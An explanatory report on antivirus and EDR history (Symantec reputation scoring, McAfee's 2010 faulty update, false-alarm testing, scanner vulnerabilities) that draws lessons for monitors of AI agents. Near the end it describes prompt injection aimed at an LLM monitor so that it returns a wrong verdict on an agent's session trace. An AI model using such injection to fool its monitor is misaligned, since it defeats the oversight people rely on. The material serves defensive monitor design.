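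Symantec accepted more errors on downloads than it would have elsewhere, because a user can restore a wrongly blocked download from quarantine, whereas blocking an important system file can crash the computer. Reputation scores could also prevent some of the worst mistakes. If a faulty signature matched a program that millions of people used, Symantec could assign that program a very high score on its own servers and overrule the signature, without first sending every customer a correction.

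### New software from small developers

A new program from a small developer shares many traits with new malware. Suppose a three-person company sends its 40 clients an update to its accounting software. The file is a few hours old, is on fewer computers than the median malicious file, and comes from a website that hardly anyone else visits. Symantec identified each file by a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does, so the next update would also start with no users.

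Business customers could make the rules stricter. Ramzan and colleagues suggested that a very large bank might admit only files that had a high reputation, at least 1,000 users, and a month of history. With 40 clients, our accounting company could not meet that standard, however careful it was. The researchers acknowledged that such a policy was "of little solace to a small software vendor," but thought many security managers would accept the trade-off.

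To reduce the harm, Symantec let customers exempt particular programs, let developers dispute a block, and looked for small vendors' software to analyze in advance. Digital signatures also helped, because a publisher's record could carry over from one release to the next. Of 2.88 million signed files that users looked up in one day, Symantec judged 2.85 million to be good. But a developer releasing its first program had no such record and might learn of a block only when a customer complained.

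An agent monitor could score plugins and skills the same way, since many customers install the same ones. Session traces would be harder to score because each session happens only once.

### Behavioral detection and EDR

Behavioral detection needs neither a sample of the malware nor data about other users. Symantec (2012) presented it as one layer of its business product, alongside file scanning and reputation. The layers also shared information. A rule strict enough to catch most new malware would flag many ordinary programs, but Symantec could use reputation data to limit the rule to files that few people had. In June 2010, its heuristic and behavioral engines were blocking about 50,000 threats a day with the help of reputation data.

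A product could confuse customers by allowing a download and then flagging it as dangerous moments later, after the program had started running and done something suspicious. Reputation and behavior could also indicate that a program was dangerous without identifying it. A signature usually comes with a name, from which customers can learn what the malware does and how to remove it. Without a name, somebody may have to investigate to find this out.

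A break-in at The New York Times showed how important that investigation could be. CNNMoney (2013) reported that Chinese hackers installed 45 pieces of malware on the newspaper's network over four months, and that its Symantec antivirus software missed 44 of them. The Times had expected an attack because it was looking into the finances of the Chinese prime minister's family, so it had asked AT&T to watch its network. AT&T soon noticed suspicious activity, and the security company Mandiant then tracked the intruders.

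Symantec replied that antivirus software alone was "not enough." In its statement, which The Next Web (2013) quoted at greater length, Symantec recommended the reputation and behavioral features and implied that the newspaper had relied on signatures. These attackers had written malware for a single target, so one detection in 45 is a poor measure of how well the product protected ordinary customers. CNNMoney described a separate test in which the consultancy Immunity took two days to break into networks protected with top-of-the-line Kaspersky and McAfee products, but could not get past Symantec's in the several days it had allowed.

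In July 2013, Gartner analyst Chuvakin (2013) proposed the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" for tools that mainly detect and investigate suspicious activity on endpoints. The industry shortened it to EDR. Mandiant's product was among the first examples.

Antivirus software mostly identified malicious files and removed them, often before they ran. EDR could reveal intrusions that involved no known malware, but usually after they had begun, and an analyst had to interpret the evidence. Gartner (2014) therefore advised companies to set up a security operations center, a team that monitors systems continuously. It predicted that detection and response would take 60% of corporate security budgets by 2020, up from less than 10% in 2014.

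Much of that money would have to pay for staff. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers, and each produces one false alert every 100 days. That makes 100 false alerts a day. If each takes 20 minutes to dismiss, the company needs more than four full-time analysts for false alerts alone.

Many companies could not keep up with the alerts from endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools. *Tactical Provenance Analysis for Endpoint Detection and Response Systems* (Hassan, Bates and Marino, 2020) reported that the tools produced so many false alarms that analysts had backlogs of investigations. Checking each alert meant tedious work through very detailed system logs. Marino worked at NortonLifeLock, the renamed Symantec, and the researchers evaluated their method on Symantec's EDR product. AI coding agents have since become another source of EDR alerts.

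### "Antivirus is dead"

In early May 2014, Brian Dye, Symantec's senior vice president for information security, told The Wall Street Journal that antivirus was "dead." According to The Register's *Symantec* (2014), Dye also said that antivirus software stopped only about 45% of attacks and that Symantec no longer thought of it as "a moneymaker in any way."

Dye soon narrowed the claim, telling Hackett (2014), "The era of antivirus-only is over." Hackett's article, *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)*, put Dye's estimate of how many threats antivirus catches at "more than 45 percent." None of the coverage explains how Symantec arrived at the figure. PBS cited a report by RedSocks, a Dutch malware detection company, which found that antivirus software had missed more than 25% of malicious files in the first three months of 2014. Dye's estimate implies that it missed about 55% of attacks,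 but the two figures may not conflict, because an attack need not involve a malicious file.

The share of attacks that antivirus stops also depends on which parts of a product count as antivirus. If signatures had stopped 45% of attacks and reputation had then blocked 72% of the remainder, as it did for downloads in 2010, the two together would have stopped about 85%. This is only a rough illustration, since the figures come from different years and measure different things.

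Symantec had commercial reasons to say that antivirus was finished. Its latest quarterly revenue was down 7% from a year earlier, and it was about to sell services that investigated intrusions and briefed companies on threats. Dye said that if customers were moving from protection to "detect and respond," growth would come from there. But antivirus products still brought in about 40% of Symantec's revenue, so an executive had little reason to exaggerate their weakness. The technical claim was probably sound as a narrower warning against relying on antivirus alone.

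### Comparing the three approaches

| | Signatures | Reputation | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threats | Poor until the vendor has a sample | Good for rare files, weaker for malware from a trusted source | Good if the malware does something recognizably harmful |
| False positives | Rare with a long, exact signature | Most likely for new or uncommon software | Common when rules are broad |
| Speed | Immediate once the signature exists | Usually at download, after an online lookup | Only after the program starts |
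| Main cost | Collecting samples and updating the database | Gathering data from millions of computers | Computing power and analysts' time |

The work each method requires is a good reason to combine them. An exact match takes little work and leaves little to investigate, so it makes sense to remove known malware that way first. Reputation can also save work. Symantec's products recognized 80% to 90% of the programs running on a typical computer as trustworthy, and did not rescan a program unless its file changed or Symantec withdrew its trust.

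Securelist noted in 2007 that signature databases needed frequent updates, while a more complex system for judging behavior could work for months without an update.

### Why signatures survived

Antivirus products kept using signatures because attackers kept using old malware and exact matching remained the most efficient way to stop it. Even in an article about antivirus being dead, Krebs on Security called it a useful layer, but warned that it would very often miss malware that arrived by email within 12 to 24 hours of its release. A Trend Micro product manual describes online reputation checks for computers in "smart scan" mode and a conventional scanning mode for others.

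Pattern matching also spread from files to behavior. Hassan and colleagues wrote that endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools compare events on a computer with databases of known attack techniques, so someone still has to know each technique and write a rule for it. Machine learning was meant to reduce the need for this work, but in 2019 researchers publicly showed that a machine-learned detector could be evaded too.

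EDR products still matched events against behavioral rules in October 2025, when *Carbon Filter* (Inam, Oliver and colleagues, 2025) reported that false positives were wearing analysts out. One promising remedy is to trace the chain of events that led to each alert, which can separate an attack from routine work. But the paper found existing versions of this tracing far too slow for the continuous streams of events that commercial products process.

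## McAfee's faulty update of April 2010

On April 21, 2010, McAfee, one of the leading antivirus vendors, released an update that wrongly flagged part of Windows as a virus. The false alarm disabled tens of thousands of business computers within hours. False alarms usually do much less harm, such as taking up some of an analyst's time or keeping a user from opening a download.

### How one signature disabled Windows

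McAfee sent its corporate customers new signatures every day in a file called a DAT. It released DAT 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement that Krebs on Security (2010) published the same day. IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained* explains that the update was meant to catch a relatively minor virus called W32/Wecorl.a. The update also matched svchost.exe, which Windows uses to run many of its background services. McAfee's product quarantined the file and in some cases deleted it.

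Windows cannot start properly without svchost.exe. The affected PCs restarted over and over, most lost their network connection, and some could no longer read USB drives. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from the US government's computer emergency team, confirmed the false positive and told users to make sure they had DAT 5959 or later, which a PC without a network connection could not download.

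Scanning this file was reasonable in itself. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of security problems, told Krebs that malware often injects itself into the svchost process. A scanner that skipped it would have left attackers a good place to hide malware.

McAfee said the error affected only Windows XP with Service Pack 3, although a few users reported trouble with Vista. The computer also had to be running version 8.7 of McAfee's VirusScan, with an option for scanning running processes turned on. McAfee said this option was off by default in most installations, but Centrality, a British network support firm, found that it was usually on after a customer upgraded McAfee's management software. Customers may therefore have had the option on without choosing it.

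Windows XP was still the usual system in business, so McAfee's tests should have caught the problem. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010) relays a McAfee engineer's explanation to a room of angry customers. A colleague with about 15 years at the company had changed the test environment to match a government defense customer's computers, and nobody restored the standard setup, so the tests missed what the update did to XP Service Pack 3. This account is second-hand, but it fits Gartner analyst John Pescatore's guess, reported by IT World Canada, that automated testing must have failed. Pescatore also said the product should have displayed a warning before quarantining such an important file.

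The update spread quickly because customers had set their systems to install new signatures as soon as possible. Pescatore said that companies had routinely tested antivirus updates seven or eight years earlier, but had mostly stopped as vendors released them more often. McAfee also had no quick way to withdraw a bad DAT, because it distributed copies to many servers. McAfee's engineer advised customers to wait before installing future updates, or to try them on a few machines first. The blogger asked what would happen if everybody waited. Somebody has to install an update first, and a customer who waits four hours has no protection from the newest malware during that time.

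### How many computers it hit

McAfee first said that the error had affected "less than one half of one percent" of its business accounts. Customers disputed this, and the next day the company changed the wording to "a small percentage," according to CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap*. The original figure may have been accurate but misleading, because it counted accounts, giving a customer with 50,000 PCs the same weight as one with 50.

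Press estimates of the number of affected computers varied widely. An AFP report in Mail & Guardian, *Rogue McAfee update paralyses PCs worldwide* (2010), put the number in the tens of thousands, while IOL's *Anti-virus program causes global havoc* reported that it could be in the hundreds of thousands. The higher estimate may be closer, since three organizations alone had more than 60,000 affected computers. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* described a multinational company with 50,000 PCs stuck restarting. The University of Michigan's health system and medical school had 8,000 of their 25,000 computers hit, and Upstate University Hospital in Syracuse, New York, had 2,500 of 6,000.

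About a third of the hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who did not have traumatic injuries. Kentucky's state police shut down the computers in their patrol cars during repairs. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst visiting Intel's headquarters, told AFP that laptops had crashed all around him and that the update "pretty much took Intel down." Intel made no official statement.

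Technicians had to visit each PC. The next day, McAfee released a repair tool that technicians could carry between machines on a flash drive.

### What McAfee paid

eWeek's *McAfee Offers to Reimburse Users Affected by Buggy Security Update* reported that McAfee apologized and promised to pay "reasonable expenses" for repairs. The terms limited reimbursement to home and home-office customers, who also got two more years of their subscription free. Businesses, which had suffered most of the damage, got a year's subscription to an automated check of their security settings and four hours of remote consulting. 404 Tech Support pointed out that small businesses had perhaps fared worst, since many had no technicians and the terms did not mention the cost of hiring one.

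Even the limited offer was unusual. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reports that several vendors had offered customers a kind of insurance against malware their products missed, but rarely compensated anyone for a false positive.

The incident reduced McAfee's revenue by $6.12 million in the second quarter of 2010, according to RTTNews' *McAfee Q2 Profit Up 38%, Tops Estimate; Guides Q3* (2010). That was a little over 1% of the quarter's revenue, and profit still rose. A commenter on McAfee's blog wrote that a company of 30,000 people had lost its network for a day, losing about $5 million in productivity. Nobody has verified that estimate, but customers as a group almost certainly lost far more than McAfee did.

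### When blocking is worth the risk

Al Huger, who worked for another antivirus vendor, commented under the Krebs article that such errors were "the downside of being more aggressive in detections." How aggressive a product should be depends on how much harm false alarms and missed threats each cause.

Suppose a product has found a suspicious file, and the probability that the file is harmful is p. If the product blocks a harmless file, the customer loses F. If it allows a harmful one, the customer loses M. A correct decision costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

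- (1 − p) × F for blocking the file
- p × M for allowing it

Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, so the product should block when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose that blocking a harmless download wastes $100 of somebody's time and that missing malware costs $1,000. The product should then block any file with more than a 100/1,100 (about 9%) chance of being malware, which includes many files that are probably harmless. At that threshold, it blocks ten harmless files for every harmful one, and the ten mistakes cost $1,000, as much as the one infection would have.

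If the suspicious file is the company's payroll program and blocking it on payday would cost $10,000, the threshold rises to about 91%. For a core system file, where F might be $1,000,000, it is 99.9%. F can be this much larger than M because a standard Windows file is identical on every computer, so a faulty signature that matches it on one PC will match it on thousands of others, whereas a minor virus may have infected only a few.

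The value of p has to take the base rate into account, and vendors rarely know it precisely. It is hard to tell 90% from 99.9% for a signature written that morning. In practice, a very high threshold means a vendor should not let an automatic system decide alone.

### Files that a product should never block

The formula assumes that blocking a harmful file does no damage. This is true of a malicious download, which the customer can do without, but a PC stops working without svchost.exe whether or not the file is infected. Blocking svchost.exe therefore does damage F in both cases, and makes sense only if p × M is greater than F. If F is larger than M, this is never true, even when the product is certain that the file is infected. The product should then repair or replace the file, or call for help, rather than simply remove it.

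For this reason, vendors keep lists of files that their products must not block. After the incident, McAfee said it would add a large list of critical system files to Artemis, its online detection service, and test any update that affected those files more carefully. According to 404 Tech Support, McAfee also planned to have three groups test each DAT before release and to open a laboratory where customers could submit a copy of their standard setup for testing. Symantec's reputation system could already overrule a signature that matched a very common program.

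A list that identified files by name would protect any virus named svchost.exe, so the product has to check each file's fingerprint or its publisher's digital signature. Microsoft changes its files with every Windows update, so the vendor has to keep its lists current. A computer that is offline also can't reach a list stored on the vendor's servers. *Malware Protection Test* (2026), from the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, warns that false alarms can be more frequent offline for this reason.

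Agent monitors could use the same reasoning, with a different threshold for each action. Pausing an agent that is summarizing a document does little harm, but stopping one halfway through moving a customer database could leave the data in two incomplete pieces. A list of actions never to block would be harder to write than a list of files, because the same command can delete a temporary folder or a company's only backup, and no fingerprint distinguishes the two uses.

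### Why customers blame a vendor faster for a false block

Customers notice a false block immediately, and the product's alert identifies the vendor responsible. Many customers have the same problem on the same morning and can compare their experiences. The vendor takes all the blame, because the computers would have worked without the product.

When antivirus software misses an attack, the failure may go unnoticed for months, as it did at The New York Times, and the vendor can then blame the attacker. Symantec could also imply that the newspaper had not used the right features. McAfee had no such excuse for its faulty update in 2010, which also worried customers whose computers never failed. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* quotes McAfee's chief executive, David DeWalt, acknowledging that for these customers "the mere possibility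 created an unwelcome distraction."

This applies mainly to false alarms about common files. If a product blocks a program that 80 people use, the press may not report it, and perhaps nobody will complain. The program's developer, who isn't the vendor's customer, bears most of the harm. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to avoid disasters like McAfee's, but a weaker one to avoid small errors about obscure software. Independent tests can partly make up for that weaker incentive.

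### How independent tests count false alarms

A test that measured only detection would give top marks to a product that flagged every file. Virus Bulletin's VB100 certification has long included clean files. For many years, a product passed only if it detected every sample from a list of malware then in circulation and raised no false alarms.

The current rules allow more misses. Emsisoft (2026), an antivirus vendor describing its own certification, writes that a product must meet both of two thresholds to pass. It can pass with a detection rate of only 75%, which earns a grade of D. In March 2026, Emsisoft's product detected 1,604 of 1,640 malware samples and raised no false alarms on 100,000 clean files. If those files are representative, the product's underlying false alarm rate is very likely below 3 in 100,000, so a company with a million files might still see up to 30 false alarms.

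AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises too many false alarms. Its March 2026 test covered 20 consumer products and 10,000 malware samples. The laboratory ran every sample that a product had not already caught, so that behavioral detection had a chance to stop it, and it scanned and ran a set of clean files in the same way. The highest award is Advanced+, followed by Advanced, Standard and Tested. These are some of the results:

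| Product | Malware missed, of 10,000 | False alarms | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure | 2 | 19 | Advanced |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 | Advanced+ |
| McAfee | 3 | 14 | Advanced |
| Microsoft | 7 | 3 | Advanced+ |
| Total Defense | 9 | 4 | Advanced+ |
| Malwarebytes | 41 | 23 | Tested |
| Panda | 83 | 54 | Tested |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 | Tested |

F-Secure missed seven fewer pieces of malware than Total Defense, but got a lower award because it raised 15 more false alarms. Eight of the 20 products lost at least one award level because of false alarms. Panda did badly on both malware detection and false alarms, so a product that raises many false alarms does not necessarily catch more malware.

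According to *Details of False Alarms* (2026), AV-Comparatives tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers an award. The laboratory ignores most of the excuses that vendors offer, such as that a program is too new, that few of their customers use it, or that it exists only in Chinese. Most of the affected files are rare. A false alarm that affected hundreds of thousands of users would seldom appear in a test run at a single point in time, because vendors either already list such files as safe or fix the mistake very quickly. The test would probably have missed McAfee's 2010 error, which lasted less than a day. AV-Comparatives argues that a careless rule that matches a rare file today could match an important one tomorrow. This seems plausible, though the test results don't show how often it happens.

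A longer test of 20 products, AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), also gave lower awards to products with high false alarm rates. The laboratory is stricter about business products. According to a factsheet that the forum user harlan4096 reposted in *AV-Comparatives* (2026), certification in July 2026 required at least 90% protection against malware and no false alarms on common business software. For other clean files, a product only had to stay out of the worst category for false alarms. This distinction roughly follows the blocking rule, since F is much larger for software that a business depends on.

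AV-Comparatives (2025) went further in a test of business security products and estimated costs in money. It combined the purchase price, "operational accuracy costs" and "workflow delay costs" into a five-year cost per computer. The Bitdefender and Check Point products had no accuracy or delay costs.

### The vendors that left MITRE's evaluation

The best-known test of EDR products is voluntary. MITRE, an American nonprofit, imitates the techniques of real attackers and publishes what each product detected. Techzine (2025) counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

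Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew from the 2025 round and gave nearly the same reason. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that the decision would let Microsoft concentrate on its own security program and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) wanted its engineers to work on its product plans, and Palo Alto Networks said it was refocusing its engineering and testing resources.

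The explanation is at least partly true. MITRE's own representative, Clancy, agreed that taking part is a lot of work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*. But the companies that withdrew are large, and smaller ones such as Cynet and WithSecure found the resources. The test may also have become less useful for marketing. Palo Alto Networks had advertised 100% detection in the previous two rounds, so another perfect score would have added little, and a lower one would have been embarrassing. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek said that a vendor reporting 100% was probably showing only the favorable results, using settings that would be unrealistic for a customer, or treating the exercise as a contest.

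Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne also sell security products for AI agents. Buyers waiting for independent tests of agent monitors may find that some large vendors don't take part, or stop once they have a good result to advertise.

### Copied verdicts

One excuse that AV-Comparatives rejects is that a file must be malware because other vendors detect it. The laboratory says it sees vendors copy each other's detections this way more and more often.

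Kaspersky had demonstrated the problem in 2010 using VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products and shares the results with their vendors. According to WeLiveSecurity (2010), the blog of the competing vendor ESET, Kaspersky created 20 harmless programs, made its own product falsely detect ten of them as malicious, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other vendors also detected files that Kaspersky had falsely marked.

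ESET, which was not among the 14, called the experiment "a little suspect" and noted that several of the vendors had flagged only one or two of the files. Panda Security acknowledged the criticism but thought the underlying problem was real. It blamed automated detection systems and said that no vendor, including Kaspersky, was immune. Vendors had an obvious reason to copy, since they were receiving far more files than their staff could examine and a competitor's verdict was free.

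When one antivirus product copies another's verdict, the verdict looks better supported than it is. Suppose a file flagged by one product has a 10% chance of being malicious, and a second product is 100 times as likely to flag a malicious file as a clean one. If the second product examines the file independently and also flags it, the probability rises to about 92%, which is high enough to justify blocking even the payroll program in the earlier example. If it only copies the first product's verdict, the probability stays at 10%.

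Shared technology has the same effect. In the March 2026 test, 15 of the 20 products flagged a harmless package called Thinkgrinder. Several of them license their detection engine from another vendor, so the 15 products use only eight separate engines. That is still a large number to make the same mistake. Some of those vendors may have copied the verdict, or the package may resemble malware.

In August 2015, Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tried to trick competitors' products into flagging harmless files. The report, which Lincoln Daily News republished, named Microsoft and AVG among the targets, and MalwareTips (2015) reproduced coverage that added Avast. According to Security Affairs' *Kaspersky accused of sabotage to harm competitors*, the former employees said the campaign had lasted more than ten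 years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. They said Kaspersky staff anonymously submitted altered versions of common files, hoping competitors would flag the originals too.

Kaspersky denied this. It said it had run a single experiment, in 2010, with useless files, and had told the press about it afterward. The only sources for the accusation are two unnamed people, and nobody has publicly proved it. The 2010 experiment does show that such a campaign could have worked. Agent monitors would be open to the same abuse if their vendors copied one another's lists of malicious skills and plugins, because a false report to one vendor could get a competitor's plugin blocked by all of them.

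### Liability for flagging software

If an antivirus product wrongly flags a company's software, the company can sue the vendor, though US law gives the vendor considerable protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is best known for shielding websites from liability for what their users post, but it also protects companies that provide the technical means to block material that they or their users consider objectionable.

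In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this protection to security software. Zango offered free videos and games to people who installed its advertising programs, and it sued Kaspersky for blocking those programs. The court held that Kaspersky was immune. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a vendor could use such broad immunity to block a competitor's software for its own benefit.

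The same court considered that possibility in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019). Both companies sold security software. In 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria and began flagging Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted programs." Enigma said the real purpose was to hurt a competitor. A lower court dismissed the case because of the Zango decision, but the Ninth Circuit revived it, holding that the immunity does not cover blocking a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. The court did not decide whether Malwarebytes had done so. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020.

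In a second decision, in 2023, the Ninth Circuit held that Malwarebytes' description of a program as "malicious" or a "threat" can be a statement of fact, which Enigma could challenge as false advertising, but that "potentially unwanted program" was only an opinion. The decision gives vendors a reason to choose cautious labels, even though customers learn less from them about what a product has found.

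Neither case would have helped McAfee's customers in 2010, because their rights depended mainly on their contracts. The Enigma decisions may matter more for agent monitoring, because some companies sell both AI agents and tools for controlling them. If such a company's monitor blocked a competitor's agent as "malicious," the competitor could make much the same argument as Enigma, and the company would need evidence that the agent had done something harmful.

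## The Witty worm and the flaws in Symantec's scanner

McAfee's update disabled its customers' computers without an attacker's help, but security products can also contain flaws that let attackers in. In March 2004, a worm called Witty entered about 12,000 computers through their firewall software and damaged their disks. In 2016, a Google researcher found flaws in Symantec's scanner that could have let a worm reach far more machines, although there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

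### The Witty worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network, usually without anyone opening a file. Shannon and Moore (2004) analyzed the Witty worm in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* for CAIDA, an Internet measurement group in San Diego. They monitored a block of about 1/256 of all Internet addresses, almost none of which belonged to real computers. Witty sent copies of itself to random addresses, so about one copy in 256 went to that block.

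The Witty worm exploited a flaw in several products from Internet Security Systems (ISS), including RealSecure and BlackICE, which inspected network traffic for signs of attack. The flaw was in the code that interpreted messages from the chat service ICQ. Slides by Weaver (2005), who worked on a later study of the worm, place it in the products' "passive analysis" of traffic. Witty could therefore infect a computer when the firewall examined a message, regardless of what the user was doing.

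The security company eEye found the flaw on March 8 and announced it with ISS ten days later, when ISS also released fixed versions. Witty began to spread the next day, a Friday, at about 8:45 p.m. Pacific time. Shannon and Moore knew of no shorter gap between the disclosure of a flaw and a worm that used it.

The worm infected 110 computers in its first ten seconds, too many for random guessing to explain. Only about 12,000 of the 4.3 billion possible addresses belonged to vulnerable computers, so about one random attempt in 360,000 would succeed. An infected computer sent an average of 357 copies a second, so it would have needed about 17 minutes to find its first victim. The worm's author must have started with a list of vulnerable computers or with many machines that were already compromised.

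Witty had infected most of the vulnerable computers after 45 minutes. Weaver gives 75 minutes for all of them. Shannon and Moore treat 12,000 as the maximum number of infected computers, because computers that changed their Internet address could appear in the data more than once. In *Witty once more*, a post from the antivirus company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) thought the figure was too low, because some machines crashed before they sent much traffic and others sat behind further firewalls that hid them from CAIDA. Both errors are plausible, and we can't tell from the available data how far they cancel out.

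After every 20,000 copies it sent, the worm overwrote 65 kilobytes at a random place on the computer's disk. On most machines this happened every 6 to 30 minutes, depending on connection speed, until the computer crashed or somebody restarted it. Within 12 hours, half of the infected machines were no longer spreading the worm. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the disk damage, though administrators were also cleaning up machines and blocking the traffic.

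Earlier worms had mostly caught people who neglected security. SQL Slammer, for example, infected at least 75,000 computers whose owners had not installed a fix that was months old. Witty's victims had all installed a firewall. They also used a fairly uncommon product, which many people had assumed had too few users for a worm to target. According to eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm*, Weaver thought Witty could have spread as fast as Slammer if it had attacked more widely used software.

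Shannon and Moore concluded that customers could not be expected to install every fix within a day. Installing every fix immediately is also risky. A customer who always waited two days would have avoided McAfee's faulty update but lost data to Witty.

### Symantec and Norton in 2016

In June 2016, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, published several flaws in the engine that Symantec used to open and examine files. He called them "as bad as it gets" (Ormandy, 2016).

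Symantec used the same engine across its product range, so the flaws affected every Symantec and Norton antivirus product on Windows, Mac and Linux. They also affected its products for scanning email and shared documents on company servers. US-CERT's *Symantec and Norton Security Products Contain Critical Vulnerabilities* (2016) counted 24 affected products and warned that a worm was possible.

Symantec's software intercepted every file as it reached the computer, so an attacker only had to send an email or a link, and the victim did not have to open anything. The engine ran with the highest privileges available, and on Windows some of the vulnerable code ran inside the kernel.

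Some of the faulty code came from open-source libraries for opening compressed files, which Symantec had built into the engine and not updated for at least seven years. During that time, other people had found and published dozens of flaws in those libraries. Symantec confirmed the lapse, which was embarrassing because antivirus companies constantly told customers to keep their software up to date.

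Symantec (2016) listed seven flaws and rated six of them high in severity, but wrote that a successful attack would typically just crash the program, though it might let the attacker run code. Ormandy had built a demonstration that ran code every time on the default settings. His assessment is therefore better supported for at least that flaw, though Symantec's "typically" may be fair for some of the others. Neither Symantec nor US-CERT knew of any real attack using the flaws.

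Some customers got the fixes sooner than others, depending on which product they had bought. Norton products updated themselves, and several business products received the fix with their daily signatures. But administrators had to install a new version of Symantec Endpoint Protection, the company's flagship business product, on Windows and Linux computers. Some mail server products also needed a manual fix, and one small-business product for Macs didn't get a fix until July 13. These delays were risky because the flaws had been public since late June, and Witty had appeared only a day after the flaw it exploited became public.

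Symantec also released signatures to detect files that attacked its scanner, but said only the patches could fully protect customers. In September, Symantec (2016) fixed two more flaws in the same engine's code for opening RAR archives, though these could only crash the program.

### Why scanners are such good targets

A parser is code that reads data in a particular format. A photo viewer has parsers for a few image formats, and a chat program has one for its own messages. Parsers are hard to write safely because data can break the rules of its format in more ways than a programmer is likely to think of.

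A scanner needs many parsers because malware can hide in a document inside a compressed archive attached to an email, and the scanner has to open each layer to find it. Vendors keep adding formats because malware can hide in any they leave out. The emulators that vendors built to catch polymorphic viruses also add complicated code. Ormandy called emulators and unpackers "a huge source of vulnerabilities" across the industry, and he had written about examples in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

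Adding parsers raises the risk of a serious flaw, even if each parser is fairly good. Suppose a product has 40 parsers, and each has a 5% chance of containing a serious new flaw in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one will have such a flaw. With ten parsers, the chance is 40%.

Most programs are also partly protected by their users' caution. If a stranger emails an odd attachment to 10,000 employees, most of them will ignore it, but the scanner will open all 10,000 copies because its job is to check suspicious files. The scanner has enough privilege to read any file and remove malware from any part of the system, so an attacker who takes control of it gets that privilege too. And since companies try to install the same product on every machine, one flaw can expose them all.

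Witty's victims and Symantec's customers therefore had much the same problem, although the product Witty attacked read network messages and Symantec's read files. A company that records everything its agents read, with a monitor on every computer, is likely to have the same problem.

### Sandboxes, safer languages and fewer parsers

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. On October 26, 2018, Microsoft announced that Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, could run in one, and said it was the first complete antivirus product to do so. Ormandy had recommended sandboxing to vendors two years earlier. Stevens (2018) explained in *Windows Defender's Sandbox* that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the sandboxed part still has to escape the sandbox to reach the rest of the system.

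Microsoft divided Defender into two processes. One has low privileges and does the riskiest work, such as opening archives and examining untrusted files. The other keeps full privileges and does what the first can't, including reading protected files and passing along the data to be examined.

This was hard to do without slowing the computer, because each exchange between the two processes takes time and a scanner may handle thousands of files in a few minutes. Microsoft had the sandboxed process request only the pieces of a file it needed, and gave both processes read-only access to a single copy of the signatures. It left disinfection, which tries to restore an infected program to its original state, in the privileged process, because an attacker who had taken over the sandbox might otherwise have used disinfection to tamper with the program.

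Many customers may not have this protection. In its documentation, Microsoft still tells administrators to turn the sandbox on with a system setting. When the sandbox is off, the privileged process examines the files itself.

Safer programming languages would prevent many of these flaws. Most of the flaws in Symantec's advisory were memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space meant for its data. C and C++ mostly leave programmers to avoid such errors, whereas Rust and Go check for them. Rewriting parsers built up over decades would be expensive, and a new parser could misread files that the old one handled correctly, causing missed malware or false alarms. Vendors could start with the formats that attackers can most easily send from outside.

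A vendor could also remove parsers for formats that hardly anyone uses. The product would then miss malware in those formats unless the customer blocked them completely. A company might reasonably block archive types from the 1990s, but blocking a widely used format such as PowerPoint would be a bad idea.

This problem is harder for an agent monitor that uses a language model to read session traces. An attacker can aim prompt injection at the monitor as well as at the agent, because both read the same web pages and files. Microsoft's design suggests a partial remedy, in which the model that reads the trace would have no tools and return only a verdict, and a separate program would decide whether to pause the agent. The attacker could then do less damage, but might still get the model to return the wrong verdict, which no choice of programming language can prevent.

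### Flaws that attackers used in 2025 and 2026

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that it has evidence attackers are exploiting. Recent entries include these endpoint and email security products:

| Listed | Product | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Trend Micro Apex One | Running commands on the management console without logging in |
| September 2025 | Libraesva Email Security Gateway | Running commands by means of an email attachment |
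| February 2026 | TeamT5 ThreatSonar Anti-Ransomware | Uploading dangerous files |
| April 2026 | Microsoft Defender | Gaining higher privileges on a computer |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Defender | Gaining full privileges on a computer |
| May 2026 | Microsoft Defender | Stopping Defender from working properly |
| May 2026 | Trend Micro Apex One | Reaching files outside the permitted folders on the server |

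The Libraesva case is the closest to what Ormandy had warned about. The product removes active code, such as macros, from files in email attachments, and the flaw was in how it did this for some compressed archives. The Hacker News' *Libraesva Email Security Gateway Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the company blamed state-sponsored attackers. Their commands ran without special privileges, a limit that Symantec's engine did not have in 2016. This helps explain why the Libraesva flaw was rated only medium in severity, at 6.1 out of 10.

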